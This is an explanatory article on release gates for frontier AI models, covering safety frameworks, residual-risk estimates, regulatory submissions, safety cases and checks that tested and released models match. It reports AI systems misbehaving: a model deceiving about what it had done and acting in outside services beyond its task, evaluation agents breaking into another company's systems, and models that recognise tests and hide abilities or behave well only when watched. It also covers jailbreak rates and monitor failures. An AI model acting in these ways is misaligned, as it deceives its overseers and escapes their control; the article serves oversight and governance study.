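# Release gates for frontier AI models: internal sign-off and submissions to regulators

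## What is a release gate for an AI model?

A release gate is a decision point that an AI model may pass only when it meets stated conditions and an authorised person approves. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, use release gates to decide whether to release a model, in what form and to whom. Since 2025, lawmakers in Europe and some US states have also imposed duties at the point of release, so a developer may have to publish an account of a frontier model's risks or submit one to a regulator.

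OpenAI reached such a gate in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it planned to release in October. The model's predecessor, the flagship GPT-6 Astra, had launched at the start of September. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the new model did not follow its operators' instructions closely enough in internal testing, and it showed "higher levels of deception" about what it had and had not done. It also took actions in outside services that went beyond its task, without asking. OpenAI held the model back on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in a statement carried by *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026).

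Jain's remark makes sense only if OpenAI had a bar and somebody there had the authority to enforce it against a launch date. A release gate requires both. The bar also needs to be set before a launch approaches. In an analysis of European rules, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) explains that a developer that fixes its acceptable level of risk in advance cannot adjust its tolerance when it is time to deploy.

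### Testing, deciding and disclosing

Testing a model, deciding whether to release it and reporting on it publicly are separate steps. They involve different people, and any one of them can fail even if the others succeed.

Testing provides evidence for a release decision. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, examined OpenAI's next flagship model before launch. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. In one set-up, OpenAI had switched off the separate filters that screen for dangerous biology, so the testers could see what the model would refuse without them. An early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The versions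 with full production safeguards had refused all along, so the finding concerned a second line of defence, the model's own refusals, rather than a gap in the finished product. The testing led OpenAI to change the model, but the decision to release it remained OpenAI's. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

The decision at a release gate is whether to accept the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards. Test results alone can't settle this, because they rarely show zero failures. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, where testers try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. This was a large improvement on the 59% refused by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one request in twelve still got past the model's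 own refusals, leaving other filters to catch it. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm one is prepared to risk and for what benefit. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

Disclosure means telling others what the company found and did, usually in a system card, a public report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on the company's own use of the model and on outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* separates the deployment decision from disclosure. One of two named executives decides on deployment after a review of residual risk, and the company publishes a "preparedness report" in connection with the release, giving its rationale. The thoroughness of a company's report is not a reliable guide to the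 quality of its decision, so outsiders who have only the system card can judge the decision only indirectly.

### What an approver can decide

The simplest outcome is approval to release the model. Meta's framework allows a model at the "moderate or lower" risk threshold to be released without special safeguards against the catastrophic scenarios that Meta tracks.

More often at the frontier, the approver allows a release with conditions. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its safety framework. With suitable tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI released the model on the condition that it run with extra monitoring, which can stop a task in progress, and with stricter refusals for accounts that OpenAI considers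 higher-risk. The company accepted that these measures would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

A limited release gives a model, or some of its capabilities, to selected users first. OpenAI gave Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers before a wider programme for defenders. One launch can thus combine general release for most uses with restricted access for the most dangerous ones. Earlier, in June 2026, OpenAI planned to limit an entire model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at first, according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

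Delay and refusal can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a clear delay on 30 November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company wanted time to develop new protections and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with progress by January. Even in this case, accounts differ about which step Anthropic postponed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training, not release.

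The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra diverge more sharply. Associated Press wrote that OpenAI was "delaying" the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that the company had confirmed it would not release the model. Gangwar called the launch cancelled but left open that the model might appear later. The difference matters inside a company because a delayed model comes back to the gate, and people need to know which requirements it must meet then. If the model is refused, its candidacy ends and the work moves to a successor.

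Meta's framework lets the approver ask for more testing or information, require more safeguards, or approve the model, but it doesn't list outright refusal as an option. A model that never meets the conditions is never approved, which may have the same effect as a refusal, although nobody ever has to decide to refuse it.

### Where gates can sit

A developer can put a gate wherever a model is about to gain new abilities or reach more people. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), an overview of company practices, sets out a rough sequence: further training, small-scale use such as within the company, large-scale public release, the addition of powers such as internet access, and irreversible deployment. It advises developers to deploy in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones, so that they can notice harm while they can still limit it.

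The earliest gates apply during training. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks after agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. In late September it again paused training of its most advanced models. The concern in both cases was what a model might do, or who might steal it, during development, before any release to customers.

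The next stage is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model within the company. Staff may use a model for real work long before its public release. Meta's framework treats loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down a system, as about equally likely under any type of deployment, including internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. These are isolated environments for research; alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment; and defences against misuse at scale for external deployment.

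A company can give limited outside access to vetted partners or to a small share of ordinary users. Meta calls release to a small share of users a "controlled deployment". Before one, Meta makes a preliminary assessment if the model is reasonably likely to be more capable than earlier models in catastrophic risk areas. The report that accompanies the full release includes what Meta learns from these users.

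The gate most people have in mind is the public release of a hosted model. The developer keeps the model on computers it controls, and customers send requests to it. If something goes wrong, the developer can tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. Withdrawing the model prevents further harm but does not undo harm already done.

Releasing downloadable weights removes that option. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. The UK government's overview says that a developer cannot recall an open model and that users may strip out its safeguards or add dangerous abilities. It also says that open models bring significant benefits, including for safety research, which may sometimes outweigh the added risk. A sensible approver would still want stronger evidence than for a hosted release of the same model, because the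 developer cannot correct a mistake at a later gate.

Developers have to decide when a major update makes a model count as new. Meta requires a new preparedness report when an update uses substantially more computing power, when the model crosses a risk threshold, or when a change such as new tools materially raises its abilities in the areas of concern. Models with smaller changes keep their earlier rating. Version numbers are a poor guide, since GPT-6.1 Astra was named as a minor revision of a model OpenAI had released weeks before, yet it failed where its predecessor had passed.

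### How release gates came about

The word "gate" comes from engineering and product development, where a project moves from one phase to the next only after a review that can stop it. AI companies adopted the idea late. In July 2023, leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House. The UK government's overview lists six areas among these commitments, including testing, sharing information, protecting model weights and researching risks. None of them obliged a company to hold a model back. The idea of holding a model back appears under a separate heading, "responsible capability scaling", which covers setting thresholds in advance and preparing to pause if safeguards are not ready.

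Developers set out this idea in standing documents now known as safety frameworks, which describe how they assess severe risks and what they will do about them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the concept in 2023, and the first framework followed that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published them.

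Most of the frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. They differ on what happens if the safeguards are not ready. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development. A framework with neither may still describe good testing, but it gives an approver no stated ground for refusing approval.

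The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, soon afterwards. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Previously, these frameworks were promises that developers could rewrite or drop.

### Notifying, submitting and awaiting approval

A public authority can have one of three roles in a company's release gate. Under a duty to notify, the developer tells the authority what it is doing and carries on. The UK government's 2023 overview suggested notifying the authorities when a model reaches a risk threshold, and again before deployment, once the safeguards and the assessment of residual risk are complete. Under a duty to submit evidence, the developer also gives officials material they can read and question, but it can launch without waiting for their verdict. Under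 a duty to await approval, the developer may not release the model until the authority agrees, as with a new medicine. The company alone accepts the residual risk under the first two arrangements, while under the third the state takes on part of that decision and part of the blame if it proves wrong.

The European Union's arrangement is the closest to a submission to a regulator. Companies that sign its Code of Practice set their own level of acceptable risk, but they give a report justifying each release to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. California requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a frontier model. New York has also passed legislation on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

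Federal review of AI models in the United States is voluntary under an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order asks some companies to give the government 30 days with a model before release but does not require licensing or pre-clearance, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, separately evaluates models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with major developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

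Release gates can be stricter in practice than these descriptions suggest. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), called the June order "voluntary in form" and drew attention to the system behind it, which includes classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. GPT-5.6 had a limited release later that month. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", so OpenAI was waiting for approval for those first customers even though the order did not require it.

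## What should the safety evidence show before a model is released?

The company or government that makes the final decision on a release needs a way to judge from test results whether the model is safe enough. The main developers and the European Code of Practice use much the same reasoning. Assessors describe how a model could contribute to a disaster and test whether it has the abilities to do so. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and tests those too. The assessors then estimate the remaining risk, allow for error and compare the result with a limit that the developer set in advance.

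### From a threat scenario to a decision

The chain starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might do what with the model's help. In one of Meta's cybersecurity scenarios, attackers use an AI system to break into an organisation with ordinary defences far more cheaply or quickly than they could without frontier AI, perhaps to hold its data to ransom.

A capability test then checks whether the model could carry out its role. Meta begins with simple hacking puzzles that have a single target and few defences. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, with ten tries at each puzzle, Meta rates the cyber risk "moderate or lower" and stops there. A model that solves 75% or more in any category gets a provisional "high" rating, which blocks the planned deployment until testers have tried the model on realistic problems. The capability threshold for confirming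 that rating is much higher. For example, the model might have to complete an attack on a corporate-scale network, from first entry to final objective, without setting off an alarm.

Passing a capability test proves that a model has an ability, but failing one may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt or tool. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties under Californian and European law, OpenAI treats the result of one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule this out.

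Once a model crosses a threshold, assessors need to know whether people can get past its safeguards and use the dangerous ability. Testers attack the protected model with jailbreaks and count how often they succeed. Meta is unusual in publishing a pass mark. On BioTIER, a test of requests that could help someone develop biological weapons, it wants safe responses at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time against a typical set of attacks. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to up to 60% of the attacked requests and still meet this mark. Meta offers the figures as an illustration, and meeting them is not enough, because it also wants strong additional evidence that the safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower".

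Residual risk is the risk that the safeguards fail to stop. Before comparing it with the limit, assessors add a safety margin to allow for their own mistakes. Commitment 4 of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires the margin to cover the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests failed to draw out its full abilities, and that people get around the safeguards or switch them off. Finally, the approver decides whether the residual risk is low enough, using rules called risk acceptance criteria.

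### Putting a number on residual risk

In principle, assessors could calculate residual risk by adding up the contributions of all the threat scenarios:

Residual risk = Σ (Pᵢ × Mᵢ × Hᵢ)

For each scenario i, P is the probability that someone attempts it in a given period, M is the share of attempts that the safeguards miss, and H is the average harm from each missed attempt. In loss-of-control scenarios, the model itself makes the attempt.

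As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone seriously tries to use a model for a biological attack, the safeguards miss 5% of such attempts, and an attempt that gets through causes 1,000 deaths on average. The expected toll is 0.10 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5 deaths a year. A cyberattack on a hospital is more likely, at 50%, and the safeguards miss 20% of attempts, but the average harm is 10 deaths. That adds 0.50 × 0.20 × 10 = 1, for a total of 6. Although the cyber safeguards miss attempts at four times the rate of the biological ones, perfecting them would save only one expected life a year, while cutting the biological miss rate from 5% to 2% would save three.

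Developers seldom publish calculations like this. They can try to measure M, but P depends on the intentions of people who mostly haven't acted yet, and H can vary by orders of magnitude. If the estimates of P and H are each off by a factor of ten, their product could be off by a factor of a hundred. Companies also have reason to worry that a published estimate of expected deaths could be used against them in court, and that publishing the calculation could show attackers which safeguards are weakest.

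The European Code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it lets them do so in words, with a score such as "moderate" or a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. In 2025, Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative, by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It judged the risk "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Two executives could both sign off on that phrase even if one took it to mean a one-in-a-thousand chance and the other a one-in-a-million chance.

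The formula is still useful without numbers because it makes clear which quantity a piece of evidence bears on. For example, a record of few attempted attacks is evidence about P, but it does not show that the safeguards work.

### What a clean test can establish

Even the miss rate, M, takes many attempts to estimate precisely. Suppose testers make 60 attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail. The observed miss rate is zero, but the testers may have been unlucky. If the safeguard missed 5% of attempts, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore roughly 5%, because at any higher rate, 60 straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts closely approximates this bound, here 3/60.

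Suppose the acceptance criterion allows the safeguard to miss at most 1% of attempts. Sixty attempts without a success are far too few to show that it meets this limit. A safeguard that missed 2%, twice the limit, would still stop all 60 about 30% of the time. To bring the upper bound on the miss rate down to 1%, testers need about 300 attempts without a success, and for 0.1% they need about 3,000. If one of the 60 attempts succeeds, the bound rises to nearly 8%.

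The calculation also assumes that the test attempts are a fair sample of the attacks to come, and that each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of the others. Real attackers break both assumptions. Someone who fails can try again, and at a 5% success rate, 20 independent tries give a 64% chance of at least one success. Attackers also adapt to what they learn and share what works. If one of them publishes a jailbreak that works on most requests, M can jump from almost nothing to almost everything for anyone who reads about it. More tests with last year's methods would not have revealed this.

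For this reason, a single miss rate is a poor summary of a safeguard's quality. An approver needs to know how much skill and time an attacker needed, whether the break worked repeatedly, and how quickly the developer would notice and fix it. The industry recommendations in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) come closer to this, calling for a strong case that safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". Anthropic says it cannot guarantee this result against attackers who keep adapting. It plans to build an internal team that is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined.

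The evidence needed also depends on how the model is released. Meta assumes that attackers can use the best available prompting techniques on a hosted model, and can also retrain a downloadable one. The case for releasing the weights must therefore rest mainly on what the model cannot do.

Safeguards can also fail without an attacker. The ai.rud.is post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, describes a gap in one of the classifiers Anthropic uses to screen for dangerous content. Requests in this gap never reached the classifier, so testing the classifier would not have helped. Anthropic noticed the gap after eleven months and then revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk.

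### What the actual rules require

The rules differ most in what they require at the acceptance step and in whether a developer may cite models its rivals have already released.

| Source of the rule | Condition for going ahead | Do rivals' models count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office's Code | Each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable under the company's own criteria, with a safety margin | Not in the general rule, but a model weaker than one already available for download is exempt from the security commitment |
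| OpenAI | Residual risk is within acceptable levels, with a safety margin | The acceptance rule does not mention them |
| Anthropic | The company explains whether and why the benefits justify the risks | Yes, with extra disclosure and approvals |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) | The model is below the thresholds, or safeguards bring residual risk to an acceptable level | Yes, for misuse |
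| Meta | Safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" | As a reference for comparison, but not as a condition |

Signatories of the Code set their own criteria, but these must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Signatories must also justify why using the criteria keeps the risk acceptable. A signatory that finds the risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it will soon become so, may not proceed until it has dealt with the problem, and it may have to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market.

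OpenAI follows this structure closely. It will not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless further safeguards reduce it enough. It also records why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail, so a later reviewer can check it. Its acceptance rule does not specify a numerical safety margin. For harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. If that is right, a release gate can do little about that risk beyond confirming that the monitoring is ready.

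Google DeepMind accepts a model for release if it falls below every capability level in its Frontier Safety Framework. A model that reaches one of the more serious levels needs a safety case (a structured argument that it is safe enough) before external release. The company says that its judgements will often be partly subjective and that it weighs safeguards against how much they hinder innovation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, calls the latest version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

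In April 2026, Meta broadened its test for dangerous models but made the consequences of meeting it milder. Under its 2025 framework, the strictest measures applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Now a model need only "substantially contribute" to one, which should cover more models. Meta also replaced "Stop" at the critical level with "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" at the high level with "Deploy with mitigations". The release decision therefore depends less on the capability threshold and more on evidence that the safeguards work.

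Meta also gives example pass marks for how a model tends to behave. Once a model can do certain tasks, such as software work that would take a person two hours or more, Meta wants it to score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and at most 50% on the Agent Misalignment test. These limits are loose for a model that will act on its own, and Meta says it will revise them as its methods mature.

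Anthropic made the largest change. The first version of its policy, from 2023, listed the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the current version, effective from July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that estimates the residual risk for each threat and explains whether the benefits justify it. These reports do not accompany every release, but Anthropic must separately analyse any public model that is significantly more capable than those already analysed.

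### Absolute and marginal risk

Anthropic's change made public a long-running dispute over whether safety standards should be absolute or marginal. An absolute standard limits the total risk a model creates, while a marginal standard limits how much the model adds to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

Absolute standards also involve a comparison, so they differ from marginal standards less sharply than the names suggest. OpenAI measures the help a model gives to a novice weapon-maker against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline for misuse. These standards are absolute because their baselines are fixed, whereas the baseline for a marginal standard rises every time someone releases a more dangerous model.

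The case for a marginal standard is that attackers will use a rival's model if it has already been released, is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. Withholding the better-protected model then prevents little harm and denies its benefits to everyone else. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said in July that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

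A rule that lets a company go ahead after admitting a high risk may also produce more candid assessments. When a finding of high risk would force the company to stop work, its assessors are under pressure to find that the risk is low.

Defenders of absolute standards worry about the cumulative effect of judging each release against what is already available. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10%, each increase looks modest, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. Developers can also cite one another's releases to justify their own. And if no leading company tries to show that its risk is low in absolute terms, releasing a model without such proof becomes normal, which makes it harder for a regulator to demand more.

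A marginal argument also works only if another model is a real substitute, and for some risks none is. A would-be attacker may not care which of two equally capable models they use, but the chance that one company's model escapes its control does not shrink because another company's model might escape too, so those risks add up. Google DeepMind's rules partly reflect this. The company considers rivals' models when judging whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough, but does not list them among the factors when the danger is a model that can automate AI research. The argument is also weak for the first developer to reach a new capability, because nobody else offers it yet.

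Anthropic tries to limit its use of the marginal argument. It promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must compare its safeguards with competitors', set out the benefits and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument is a major reason for going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. When Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it reverts to a stricter rule and delays until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The difficulty is that Anthropic itself decides whether it is ahead, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

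Anthropic's August 2026 report covers both marginal and total risk, a choice that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Covering both seems the right minimum, because an approver who sees only the marginal figure cannot tell whether the total has become intolerable.

The marginal argument may not be enough for companies that sign the European Code. Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed only if the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. A company that found those risks unacceptable could hardly satisfy the measure by showing that a rival's were worse. It would have to build the comparison into its acceptance criteria beforehand and convince the AI Office that those criteria still keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic says it will use separate documents to meet legal requirements that go beyond its policy.

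### Safety cases

As models pass more capability thresholds, lists of test scores become less useful on their own, and developers turn to safety cases. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where operators must argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. Reviewers can then see which evidence the main claim depends on most and what would follow if that evidence were wrong.

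A developer might claim, for example, that a model used inside an AI company will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic describes several ways to support this claim. The developer can show that the model is not capable of undetected sabotage. It can restrict the model's access, review its code and monitor its actions so that an attempt would fail. Or it can provide evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive or sabotage. A case for an early model can be simple and rest mostly on its limitations.

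That argument weakens as models improve. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but according to ai.rud.is, the company was noticeably less confident because the models had saturated its best task-based tests. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a test can no longer show how far the model is from a threshold, so the safety case has to rely more on other evidence.

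A safety case has an inherent weakness because its author usually wants to release the model. An outside reviewer can help find problems, as METR has done in its reviews of Anthropic's reports since 2025. METR agreed with the conclusion of the 2025 sabotage report but questioned some of the argument and evidence. In its review of the equivalent report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear and agreed that the risk was low, but saw problems with the reasoning in "multiple places".

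In May 2026, METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The risk may well have been as low as Anthropic thought, but that matters less to an approver than it might seem, because safety cases are required so that the developer has to make the argument. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

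### When a model recognises the test

All of this evidence depends on the model behaving in tests much as it will in use. A model that can recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, may act differently as a result. It might hide a dangerous ability and so stay below a capability threshold, or behave well in a test of its honesty and badly afterwards. More tests of the same kind do not help, because a model that always behaves well when it recognises a test would pass those too.

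In its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR raised the concern that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour, and that some misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is. Evaluation awareness does the most damage once a model is too capable for a developer to argue that it couldn't cause serious harm, because the safety case then relies on tests of the model's tendencies.

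Developers have begun to treat a model's ability to change its test performance selectively as a risk in its own right. One of Meta's threat scenarios is that test results consistently fail to predict how a model behaves in deployment. Meta compares a model's results on target tests and control tests to check whether it can change its performance selectively. At a more advanced stage, Meta checks whether the model can do this while evading monitoring, and if Meta cannot rule this out, it counts the model as having the ability. Meta also keeps some safety tests away from the teams that train its models, so that training does not teach a model to pass them.

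Google DeepMind's threshold is reached when a model is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that the company cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". After a model reaches the threshold, the company periodically reassesses the risk, including the risk from using the model within Google, and adds safeguards where it judges them necessary, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

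Anthropic plans to combine behavioural tests with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which may reveal things that the model's answers do not. It also plans to test its auditing methods by having people plant problems and try to hide them from the audits. Neither technique yet lets a developer put a firm upper bound on the risk, as is possible for a miss rate.

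An approver should therefore give more credit to safeguards that would hold even if the model were trying to defeat them. For instance, limits on a model's access to sensitive systems do not rely on the model behaving well, although testers still have to check that it cannot get around them. Anthropic expects the problem to become harder when AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment. It recommends that developers then consider whether the models have manipulated much of the key evidence.

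## How can reviewers check that the tests, the documents and the released model agree?

Good test results are of little use if they come from a different model than the one the company releases. Engineers change safeguards late in development, documents go out of date, and staff may skip a measure that the safety framework requires. Reviewers can look for these mismatches without redoing the tests. They compare the tested version with the released one, the company's documents with one another, its promises with what its staff did, and its account of training with the training records.

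### The version tested and the version released

Customers use a model's weights together with its standing instructions, filters, tools, limits on how long it may reason, and rules about who can access what. A change to any of these can change a test result, and the number of versions grows quickly. SecureBio, for instance, tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra in under three weeks. A reviewer therefore needs a list of the exact version of each component behind every test result the approver relies on, to compare with the same list for the launch.

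The weights are easy to check. Engineers can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, and check that the tested and released files have the same one. To check the rest of the system, testers can rerun some of the earlier tests on the finished product. Suppose a mistake at launch makes a filter miss 5% of the requests it used to stop. Rerunning 100 of those requests would reveal at least one miss 99.4% of the time. If the filter misses only 1%, the same rerun would reveal no misses about 37% of the time. A quick rerun will therefore catch a filter that someone forgot to switch on, but it may not catch a slight decline in the filter's performance.

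Requests in the rerun should also take the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in its filtering, during which the classifier could have passed every test because the affected requests never reached it.

Often the approver has to accept some mismatch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a coding model released that February, describes 3,526 hours of attacks on the Safety Reasoner, an AI monitor that blocks dangerous cybersecurity content. The attackers found six complete universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that worked on all six sample requests, and 132 other cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. But they tested the monitor with earlier models, first GPT-5.2-Thinking and later GPT-5.2-Codex. During the testing, OpenAI also changed the monitor's configuration several times and revised its policy on what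 counts as dangerous. The company thought the newer model could change some results, "but likely not significantly". That is plausible because the monitor is separate from the model, but OpenAI's assessment doesn't cover the changes to the monitor itself. The obvious remedy is to retry the successful attacks on the final version.

Google's release of an updated Deep Think on 12 February 2026 raised the more basic question of which model customers were using. Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini spends more computation on each problem. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google published no new safety results with it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account of the dispute from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, Gallagher reports that Google told the group that the mode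 ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (Google's name for a system card). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, according to Google, the new model's "upgraded core intelligence" had debuted in Deep Think the week before. Users therefore appear to have had a new model for seven days while Google cited the old model's evaluation. Comparing the hashes of the evaluated and released models would have shown within minutes whether they were the same.

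Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, took a different view of the episode while people still believed that only the mode had changed. In comments reproduced in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, he argued that anyone could get similar abilities out of an existing model by spending more on computation, so developers should measure what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computation per problem. Later changes of mode would then be less worrying, because the first round of tests would already have covered them. The post replies that working out how to spend the $1,000 well is a large part of the difficulty, so a product that does it for the user still helps an attacker. On either view, the computation budget belongs among the settings the reviewer compares.

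### Whether the documents match

A launch produces several accounts of the same model: the system card, the risk classification under the safety framework, any filings with regulators, the internal decision record, and executives' public statements. To compare them, a reviewer can trace every appearance of each important number or limit back to a single test record, noting the model version, the date and the scoring rule.

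The scoring rule matters because the same test can produce two different scores that are both correct. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or deliberately held back on 30% of the questions, which lowered its published score. But when OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts such answers as successes so that refusals cannot hide an ability. The two scores could therefore differ by up to 30 percentage points, and a regulator who saw one in a filing and the other in a system card would have reason to suspect an error.

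Differences in wording are harder to spot. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex reached its framework's High level of cybersecurity ability, but was treating the model as High as a precaution. Altman called it the first model to reach that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The two statements give readers different ideas of how much OpenAI knew.

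Two documents may also use the same term in different senses. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, with threats to human existence as an example. California's SB 53 defines the term by numerical thresholds, which Nolan summarises as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic deals with the legal definition in a separate compliance framework, to keep its own policy focused on the most important measures. Gallagher objects that the compliance framework is much thinner and attaches no binding safeguards to its tiers of risk. A reviewer has to establish which of the two documents each claim of compliance refers to.

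Sometimes one of the documents does not exist yet. In 2025, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that April, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". The campaign group PauseAI, in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accused the company of breaking the promises it had made to governments at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google said the first release was experimental and the card would follow when the model became generally available. This is a weak defence if the public can already use the model, because calling a release experimental does not reduce the risk. Reviewers can avoid the argument by agreeing beforehand which documents must be public when the first outside users get access.

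Google has since published far more. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October and runs to more than 90 pages, with separate assessments of weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control. The longer report gives reviewers more to check. The February card for Gemini 3.1 Pro only briefly summarised the tests for severe risks, so reviewers had little to compare with other documents.

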